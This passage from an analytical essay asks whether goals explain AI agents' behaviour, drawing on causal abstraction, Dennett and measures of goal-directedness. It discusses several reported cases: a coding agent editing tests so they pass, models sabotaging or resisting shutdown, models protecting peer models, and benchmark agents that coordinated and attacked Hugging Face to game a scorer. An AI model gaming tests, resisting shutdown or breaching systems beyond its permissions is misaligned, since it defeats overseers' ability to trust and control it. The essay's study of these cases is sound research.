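The difference is largest for the goal and shrinks as the description becomes either finer or coarser.

But this depends on what we are trying to explain. Suppose that the agent can reach A by a slow route or a fast one, and that only state 1 sends it along the slow route. If we ask why the agent took the slow route, "its goal was A" scores only 33 points, because only one of the three states with that goal leads to the slow route. "It was in state 1" scores the full 100. The best explanation for where the agent went is therefore different from the best explanation for how it got there, even in the same run. If state 4 had also led to a slow route, the best answer would have been "state 1 or 4", a group that includes states with different goals and that we might call caution.

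It was suspiciously easy to make the goal the better explanation. We grouped states 1, 2 and 3 because they lead to A, so "its goal was A" could mean only "it was in one of the states that lead to A", which is true but explains very little. A goal in the full sense should also persist when circumstances change, which we should test by changing them. If someone closes the fast route and the agent in states 2 and 3 takes the slow one to A, the three states share more than the outcome we used to group them. If the agent in state 2 heads for B instead, the label "goal A" was wrong for that state. Researchers who measure goal-directedness from behaviour look for patterns of this kind.

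A defender of chaining has a good reply to this example. They can give a table of all six states and what the agent does in each, instead of only saying "it was in state 1". The table omits no dependence, so it explains both the exit and the route. In later work, Woodward accepts that proportionality permits coarse variables without requiring them. He adds that in practice nobody has the complete physical explanation, because we never know a system's exact physical state or the exact laws. This practical point is less convincing for a neural network, because researchers can record its weights and activations exactly. But they can't write out the full table, because a real network can be in far too many states to list. To make a usable one, they would have to group the states, and the goal might be one of the groups.

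### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is more radical than a complaint about detail. If it works, the higher-level cause isn't a cause at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as four claims that are plausible separately but seem inconsistent together:

- Some events have mental causes.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
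- Mental causes of behaviour are distinct from physical causes.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in cases such as a house that burns down because lightning and a dropped match happened to strike it together.

For an agent, the argument is that the weights, the context and the random draws were enough to produce the edit to the test file. If the goal is distinct from them, it added nothing to causing the edit. If it isn't distinct, we can explain the edit by describing the computation, without mentioning the goal. The edit also isn't like the burning house, because the goal and the computation aren't independent causes that happened to coincide.

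List and Menzies reply that being sufficient for an effect is different from making a difference to it. They use research by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in monkeys and predicted from average firing rates which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate. Suppose one particular sequence realises a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit. That sequence is sufficient for the reach, but if it had not occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would have reached anyway. By the difference-making test, the intention caused the reach and the sequence did not.

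Kim would object that causation is production, a stronger relation in which the cause generates the effect. List and Menzies find this notion unclear. If it only means that the cause reliably suffices for the effect, then contraceptive pills cause a man who takes them not to get pregnant. Production is easier to understand in a neural network, since we can follow the arithmetic from the context to the action. But we can grant Kim that the computation produces the edit and still ask what explains the edit.

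Their more surprising result concerns causes at two levels. Let M be a goal, N the internal state that realises it and B the behaviour. Suppose M makes a difference to B. Whether N does too depends on the most similar situations in which N is absent:

- If B still occurs in some of those situations because the agent has the goal in another form, N isn't a difference-making cause. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower one.
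- If B is absent from all of them, N and M are both causes.

There is also upwards exclusion, in which only the lower-level state makes the difference. For example, being in state 1 made the difference to whether the agent took the slow route, but having goal A did not.

The answer therefore depends on which situations count as most similar. If a small disturbance would have moved the maze agent from state 1 to state 2, then state 1 did not make the difference to its leaving by A. If the same disturbance would have moved it to state 4, the agent would have left by B, so the state and the goal were both causes. For a pigeon, we readily assume that the colour most similar to scarlet is another red. Networks have no such agreed ordering, though researchers could get some evidence by slightly disturbing the activations and counting how often the agent still does the same thing. In *List and Menzies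 on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account, builds an alternative on Yablo's earlier work, and questions whether exclusion fails for difference-making causes.

Even if List and Menzies are right, their argument only rules out a weaker view than the chaining thesis. The average firing rate that Andersen and colleagues found by recording neurons is itself a neural quantity. It is proportional to the reach because it ignores the exact sequence of firing. Features and circuits also leave out detail, so a well-chosen one might pass the proportionality test where a log of exact activations would fail. Ruling out circuits as well would require showing that the agent would have done the same thing through a different circuit. Aghzal and colleagues found a small case of this in which their model could pick a page element either from the list of actions or from its own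 history.

### Control variables in AI systems

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. On List's account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. Only the third condition matters here, and a system meets it if its intentional states, such as goals, are the difference-making causes of what it does. For example, a voter's intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of her arm if she wouldn't raise it without the intention, and would still raise it in similar circumstances if she had the intention.

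List also puts this in terms of control variables, which are quantities that systematically change an outcome when someone alters them. A particular microstate of a voter's brain is too specific to be a control variable for how they vote. People who want to change someone's vote usually do better by giving them information than by acting on their neurons. For an AI system, we should ask whether the control variables always lie at a low algorithmic level or sometimes at the level of representations and goals. If citing a goal is sometimes more accurate, informative and economical than citing the algorithm, the system has causal control.

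List does not claim that any current system meets this criterion, and thinks that for some systems, describing them as having goals adds nothing. We could describe a chess computer as an agent whose goal is to pick the move that scores best on some objective, but a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next explains its play just as well. The same goes for a thermostat. List would attribute free will only where describing a system as making choices is clearly the better explanation, which includes cases where the system is so complex that no other explanation is feasible in practice.

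Feasibility, however, depends partly on our tools. If researchers could one day trace a coding agent's circuits as easily as an engineer reads a thermostat's wiring diagram, they would have one less reason to describe the agent by its goals. List can answer that a successful explanation by goals is evidence of agency, not its definition, so better tools would change only what we know about the agent. A more serious difficulty is that List contrasts goals with low-level algorithms, while interpretability researchers work largely in between. The "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a control variable at this intermediate level. If the control variable for test editing turned out to be similar, List could count it as a representational state, and a defender of chaining could count it as a link in the chain.

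### Causal abstraction, step by step

We need a precise definition of "summarises" to settle whether a goal summarises a set of circuits. The theory of causal abstraction provides a formal one, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it means for a system to implement a computation.

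They start from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each activation. A short hypothesis about what the network computes is one too. To intervene on a model is to override one of its rules, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. The test then has four steps:

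1. Write the hypothesis as a small, high-level model H.
2. Choose a map τ that translates states of the detailed, low-level model L into states of H.
3. Intervene on L, and make the corresponding intervention on H. If *i* is the intervention on L, ω(*i*) is its counterpart on H.
4. Run both models and compare the results.

H is an exact abstraction of L if the results agree for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart:

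τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(ᵢ))

We therefore get the same answer whether we intervene before or after translating between the two models. This is a much stronger condition than requiring them to give the same outputs when there is no intervention.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. A circle with a circle and a star with a star count as a match, since both pairs are "same", and so do two pairs of unlike objects. The obvious algorithm checks one pair, checks the other, and compares the two verdicts. In a small hand-built network for the task, two units handle the pair x₁ and x₂:

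h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so the map translates h₁ = h₂ as "same" and anything else as "different". We can test this by giving the network two matching pairs, for which it should answer "yes", and then using activation patching to replace h₁ and h₂ with the values they would have had if the objects in their pair had differed. In the high-level model, one verdict is now "different" and the other is still "same", so the answer should change to "no". If the network's answer also changes, in this case and in all the others like it, the two units together play the role of the verdict.

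The same test works for the maze. Let H have one variable, the goal, which determines the exit, and let τ translate states 1, 2 and 3 as goal A and the others as goal B. If we replace the agent's state with any of the three states from runs with goal B, the agent should leave by exit B. It does, so the goal is an exact abstraction for the choice of exit. The goal is not an exact abstraction for the choice of route, because H does not distinguish state 1 from state 2. A more demanding H would also include which routes are open and predict the agent's path when one is closed. If swapping the goal still had the predicted effect in every case, we would have evidence for a goal in the full sense.

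For the coding agent, H might have a variable for its aim, with the values "make the test pass" and "correct the rounding". Geiger and colleagues note that one can unroll a system with feedback into a sequence through time, so the agent's loop is no obstacle in principle. But the detailed model would have to include the context as well as the activations. If the agent wrote "I need to get this test passing" at step three, a researcher could change the aim in the activations at step thirty, but the agent could still read the old aim from the text at step thirty-one.

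Agreement between the models also does not settle where the goal is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact abstractions in general. To locate each high-level variable, we must assign it a separate block of low-level variables, leaving any remaining ones unused. Geiger and colleagues call such an abstraction constructive. This requirement is usually too strict for trained networks, because features rarely line up with separate sets of neurons. In earlier work on the task with two pairs, researchers including Geiger found no suitable blocks of neurons in a trained network. They did find suitable blocks after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation of this sort before the division into blocks. In their view, the network implements the algorithm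 if we can find a suitable translation and suitable blocks.

### When any algorithm fits any network

If we allow translations, we have to decide which ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. There must be no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and must have, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

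The rough reason is that if a layer still contains everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and convert any change to that variable into activations that lead to the right output. The map itself can then perform all of the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

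They also trained such maps on real networks. One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". Their algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name that completes the pattern. They measured how often the result of a swap in the network matched the algorithm's prediction. With a flexible non-linear map, the match reached 100% in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The flexible map also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that fail at the task. In a small network with random weights, the match for the algorithm that compares two pairs was over 80%.

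This matters for claims about goals. Suppose someone reports that a variable for "wants the test to pass" fits the coding agent's activations under every swap they tried. With a powerful enough map, the variable might have fit equally well even if the agent had wanted something else, or nothing. They should at least fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, and doubt the claim if the map does as well there.

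Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones, such as rotations. In a Pythia language model with 410 million weights, the match under a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the naming task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as one would hope from a good test. However, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these may partly learn the task themselves. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have trained small recurrent networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear map may miss a real variable and an unrestricted one can find any variable we like. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) narrows the choice further by using linear maps that cannot make any vector longer,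 though more than one map may still fit.

Geiger and colleagues respond differently. They accept that, in a minimal sense, the network does implement all those algorithms, since each map gives a researcher real control over it. But they don't think every such implementation explains much. We usually want an explanation to tell us what the system will do in cases we haven't seen, not just to account for one fixed list of inputs and outputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows once she can tell "up" from "down". If she can't, we were wrong about the algorithm, or at least about how general it is.

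There is some evidence that this requirement is useful. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, the match was poor, even though it had been nearly perfect on new sentences with familiar names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. For an agent, we could fit the map for a goal on runs in some repositories and test it in others, with different bugs and different ways to cheat. That would be a demanding test, but a goal that we can find only in the runs used to fit the map explains little.

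### Who chooses the variables?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises a similar difficulty for proportionality itself. Woodward's account, in the version she discusses, places too few constraints on which variables we may use. She argues that it therefore either gives no preference to high-level explanations or recommends ones so abstract that they are almost empty.

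Both problems arise in the maze. Suppose we use a variable with only two values, "state 1", which leads to A, and "state 4", which leads to B. Then "it was in state 1" is a perfect difference-maker, and the goal loses its advantage, which depended on counting states 2 and 3 among the alternatives. For the second problem, suppose the agent would also leave by A if an operator took over and steered it there. Then "its goal was A, or an operator steered it to A" covers more of the cases in which the agent reaches A, and so omits less than the goal does. We could keep adding causes until the explanation amounted to "something happened that leads to A".

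Blanchard (2020) replies in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that interventionism does favour moderately abstract explanations, because they balance specificity and generality well. This is plausible for the longer list. If we know only that the agent had goal A or that an operator steered it, we cannot predict what would happen if the operator left the room or someone closed the fast route. Knowing that its goal was A lets us at least predict that it will look for another way to A. This prediction might be false, and we cannot test it by considering proportionality alone. We have to close the route and watch what the agent does.

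## Goals and policies inferred from behaviour

Closing a route in the maze also distinguishes a goal from a policy. If the agent has always taken the fast route to exit A, the policy "take the fast route" and the goal "get to A" both fit every run. Once someone closes that route, we can predict from the goal that the agent will take the slow one, but we can't predict anything from the policy.

We only have records of what an agent did in some situations, and a goal is a hypothesis about what it would do in the others. If we had the agent's complete policy, which also covers situations where a route is closed, a goal would add nothing to it.

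A short policy can predict behaviour as well as summarise it. A developer could use the rule "the coding agent edits a test once the same error has come back four times" to predict the next edit, and might find that the rule was wrong. If the developer makes the test file read-only, the rule no longer helps to predict what the agent will do, but knowing its goal still could. If the goal is a passing result, the agent should look for another way to get one, whereas if the goal is correct rounding, it should keep working on the code or report that it is stuck.

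### Stances and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are entitled to ascribe goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay "True Believers", describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's make-up, as when we work out how a rock will slide down a slope. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with their computers. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

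A circuit explanation of a language model is probably closest to the design stance, although training rather than a designer produced the circuits. Explaining the model's behaviour by saying "it wants the test to pass" takes the intentional stance.

Dennett holds that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system reliably predicts its behaviour, there is no further question about whether it really has them. To argue that goals are still not a matter of taste, he imagines Martians who can predict human society particle by particle without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. They would get every prediction right but miss an objective pattern, such as what two children pulling at the same toy have in common with two firms bidding for the same contract.

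In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a picture made of black and white dots contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description can be imperfect, since "five black bars" plus a list of the dots that don't fit may still be much shorter than the full list. Two people may find different patterns in the same dots, with different numbers of exceptions, and there may be no fact about which is right.

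By this standard, the coding agent has a goal if attributing one to it lets us describe many runs briefly and predict new ones, with a tolerable number of exceptions. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) similarly regard the grammatical structures that linguists describe as real patterns, useful for understanding both brains and language models.

Dennett also distinguishes the claim that a system's behaviour contains the pattern we call a desire from the claim that a similar pattern inside the system produces that behaviour. People often confuse the two, but as with Newell's knowledge level, we can doubt the second without doubting the first.

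### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, it responds to its inputs by a fixed rule. If it is an agent, it acts so as to reach some goal, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

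The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it follows a rule that picks its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules, even before allowing for errors. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons. The table gives −ln P(actions | hypothesis) for each hypothesis, so lower values are better, and a value lower by 1 means that the actions are about 2.7 times as probable under that hypothesis.

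| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to a balloon is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent. Even the inefficient path is evidence of a goal, because the balloon was hard to reach and a triangle following a simple rule would rarely get there. The fourth result depends on the researchers' choice to let the agent change its goal partway, which lowered the probability somewhat. When they required a single goal throughout, the agent's number rose to 92.1 and the device became the better explanation.

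Orseau and colleagues note that the intentional stance can suit even a purely reactive system. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win" takes four words. By contrast, List thought that a fixed rule explains a chess computer's play as well as a goal does, but this is plausible only if we can state the rule briefly.

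This argument is limited in a way that helps defenders of chaining, because a device can itself contain a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that, if we ignore running time, describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of such a planner. The comparison can therefore show that a simple reactive rule is a bad description, but not that every mechanical description is.

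### What if actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise Orseau and colleagues' method because it considers only what a system actually does. It could therefore mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would be very good at stopping water without trying to. Kenton and colleagues add that the method can't work when there are very few possible behaviours, because a single choice between left and right is already too short to compress.

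"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is one, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They work through the example of a mouse between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

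0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that always goes right might want cheese or might just have a habit of turning right. To find out, the researcher moves the cheese, so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The researcher could also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. It should then aim away from the cheese in order to reach it, which no habit of approaching cheese would predict.

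A thermostat alone isn't an agent under this test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The trained policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

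A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its weights are frozen too, but it can read in its context that a command now has a different effect and choose a different one, so it could pass the test within a single run. Its success will depend on what the scaffold keeps in the context, which is a further reason to ascribe the goal to the whole loop. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes this test in its definition of agency but also requires the system to be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. Behaviour alone might not show whether a system meets that requirement, since we could see it adapt without knowing what it represents.

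### How much a goal predicts

Both of these methods sort systems into two kinds, though Orseau and colleagues attach a probability to the answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. They write the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. For a single decision, they then suppose that the system chooses option d with probability

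π(d) = exp(β U(d)) / Σ exp(β U(d′))

where U(d) is the utility that d can be expected to bring and the sum runs over all the options. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system picks the best option more and more reliably. The researchers use whichever β fits the behaviour best, so that an agent can make mistakes and still count as having the goal. The score is the average of ln π(d) for the choices the system makes, minus what we would get by guessing.

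Take a mouse that sees cheese on one side and goes towards it with probability p. The best-fitting model also gives that choice probability p, and guessing gives it probability ½, so the score is

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 this is 0.693 − 0.095 − 0.230, or about 0.37 nats per decision. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) The score falls to 0.19 at p = 0.8 and to zero at p = 0.5, where the goal predicts the choice no better than chance. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice.

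Small scores add up over many decisions. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 27 trials out of 30, the total is about 11 nats, meaning that sequence of choices is about 62,000 times as probable under the goal as under guessing. A long trajectory could provide strong evidence of an agent's goal even if each step provides little. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that the score is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the outcome in question. However, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because the measure treats reliable avoidance as equally goal-directed. They mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

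Measures of goal-directedness, like proportionality, depend heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. For the coding agent, it would make more sense to define utility over the state of the repository. If we measured only whether the rounding was correct, an agent that aims to pass tests might appear to have no goal.

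### Many goals for one behaviour

A high score for one goal doesn't rule out others. Inferring a utility function from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, is difficult because many utility functions fit any given behaviour. In the extreme case, a utility function that values every outcome equally makes every policy optimal. More data helps only if the goals would lead to different actions. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, the triangle once moved away from one balloon along a corridor that led to the other three, and the calculation couldn't identify which of the three the triangle was heading for until the paths divided.

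The goal that best fits an agent's behaviour may also differ from the one that shaped it. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for an agent rewarded for reaching any square in a region. As they enlarged the region, the true reward predicted the agent's moves less well, because more policies would have earned it. But the agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares still predicted its moves well. An observer would have inferred a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimised for.

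A means to a goal can also look like a goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions are connected to its target only through an intermediate state, the system will seem at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the target. For example, someone who needs money next week, and can get it only by having money tomorrow, will seem at least as intent on having it tomorrow as on having it next week.

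Alexis Bellot and colleagues showed in 2025 that such inferences are limited even on the favourable assumption that an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. They derived bounds on how precisely anyone can predict what the agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour alone.

Several goals can explain the same behaviour in a language model. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating a human instinct to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". All three explanations predict that a model will protect another model, but a general aversion to harm should also extend to other kinds of agents, while solidarity among AI systems should not.

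### Inability and incoherence

A low score can mean that the system is bad at achieving its goal. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go towards the cheese only 60% of the time and score 0.02 nats, however hungry it is. The coding agent's thirty failed repairs are also ambiguous. The agent may be trying hard to correct the rounding but not understand the library, or it may be able to correct the rounding but not be trying. To find out, a researcher would have to test separately whether the agent can do each part of the repair when asked directly.

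Errors may also have no goal behind them at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by running models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make errors that come mostly from bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

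The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, safety questions and software repairs. For the repairs, they recorded which of a project's tests passed after each attempt. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those tasks may simply have been harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Variance again accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer attempts.

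Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

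This is a good reason not to look for a hidden goal behind every mistake. An agent with a goal in the full sense should notice when it strays and correct course, so its results need not vary more as runs get longer. But these findings apply less well to behaviour like test editing. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, on which they believed training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They expect bias to dominate when training has rewarded the wrong thing.

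Their measure also treats any rare behaviour as mostly incoherent. For example, each of the coding agent's fifty runs could score 1 if it ends in an edited test and 0 if not, with 0 as the right result. If forty runs end in an edit, the average is 0.8, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16, so 20% of the error is incoherent. If only five do, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so 90% of the error is incoherent. Yet the agent might have persistently pursued a passing test in each of those five runs, so variation between runs doesn't show that it was aimless within any of them.

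### Why models resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. One obvious explanation was that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this in a similar set-up with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of maths problems. When it received the third one, it was also told that asking for the next would shut down its machine. If it obeyed, it could not submit its answers.

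The researchers ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately.

| Version | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| The model learns in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
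| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% overstates resistance because it includes runs in which the model first tried to save or submit its answers. The last two rows are the most useful for judging the survival explanation. If the model valued survival for its own sake, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more. It should also have resisted a shutdown that came after the task, which would have been just as final. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate in each case is probably below about 0.3%.

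The researchers also read the model's written reasoning. After the advance warning, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least keep its progress. The researchers concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. This explanation still relies on a goal, because the ambiguity would not have led to resistance if the model had not been trying to finish the maths problems. It had to stay switched on to finish them, so its behaviour would look the same whether staying on was a means or an end.

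The evidence has some gaps. In 89% of the runs that failed after a warning, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, so it may have thought it was solving a puzzle. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but often didn't end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. A later Palisade paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put general instructions, than when it was in the user's message, a difference that a simple wish to survive wouldn't explain.

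A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up objected that the result was less reassuring than it sounded. The commenter argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a model that reasons its way to this conclusion in one task may do so in many others, and clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of the investigators replied that the experiment supported only a narrower claim, that the model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task. The investigator said the model might also have learned a general tendency to preserve itself in training, but that this wasn't needed to explain the results. The two agree about what the model did in all five versions but disagree about what it would do in untested situations.

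### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents attacked to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that investigators of such incidents should ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

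METR then investigated this attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes it to a different motive. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept their results.

Part of the argument is that stealing answers would have done little for the agents. They could already produce the answers the benchmark asked for, and many were confident that nobody could solve their tasks in the intended way. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and reject one obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. Much of the agents' conduct therefore makes sense only in light of this false belief, the kind of case the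 intentional stance handles well. A defender of chaining can reply that the false belief is also part of the chain, because the agents got it from a paper they had read about the benchmark.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a shorter summary with the same title that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Other reasons were to get solutions to specific tasks or access to shared resources.

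The agents can't have cared only about passing their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances, to get information that only the others could use. Many of these had little to lose, since they were near the end of their budgets or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". But one agent abandoned such an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high. A single motive accounts for most of what the 700 agents did, but the exceptions have to be listed separately, like the dots that don't fit Dennett's description of the bars.

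This evidence is weaker in one respect than Google DeepMind's. METR mostly had records of what had happened, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what produced its behaviour. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They relied largely on a model that had carried out roughly 5% of the activity. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* raised this problem and objected that the investigators seemed unable to run experiments that removed one possible cause at a time. One commenter blamed the benchmark's large share of impossible tasks, which leave an agent with no honest way to succeed. That explanation is compatible with METR's because it concerns why the agents came to care about the scorer.

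A more direct test would have been to run the agents again after telling them exactly how the scorer worked. Most of them should then have stopped attacking Hugging Face if they had done so to learn about the scorer, but should have continued if they had been looking for solutions. METR could not run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use, even by its own researchers.

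## Whether goals and plans can be found inside the model

METR had to infer the motives of OpenAI's agents largely from what the agents wrote. A researcher who could read an agent's goals directly from the network would not have to trust its messages. But anyone who looks for a goal in a network needs to know what would count as finding one, and philosophers disagree about that.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the two main positions on what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that the right pattern of behaviour is enough. On their view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that the system also needs an internal state that represents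 what it believes or wants and plays the right part in producing its behaviour.

Suppose all fifty of the coding agent's runs fit the goal of making the test pass, but nothing in the model represents a passing test. The agent's behaviour comes instead from many separate habits, such as retrying after an error and copying the actual output over the expected one. An interpretationist would still say the agent has the goal. A representationalist would say it only behaves as if it did, so "it wanted the test to pass" doesn't explain the edit.

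Representationalism is hard to use in support of the higher-level thesis, because if goals and plans are internal states, a defender of chaining could add them to the chain like any other feature. Interpretationists avoid this problem, because a pattern across fifty runs isn't a component of any one run. But they can't expect to settle whether an agent has a goal or plan by looking inside the model.

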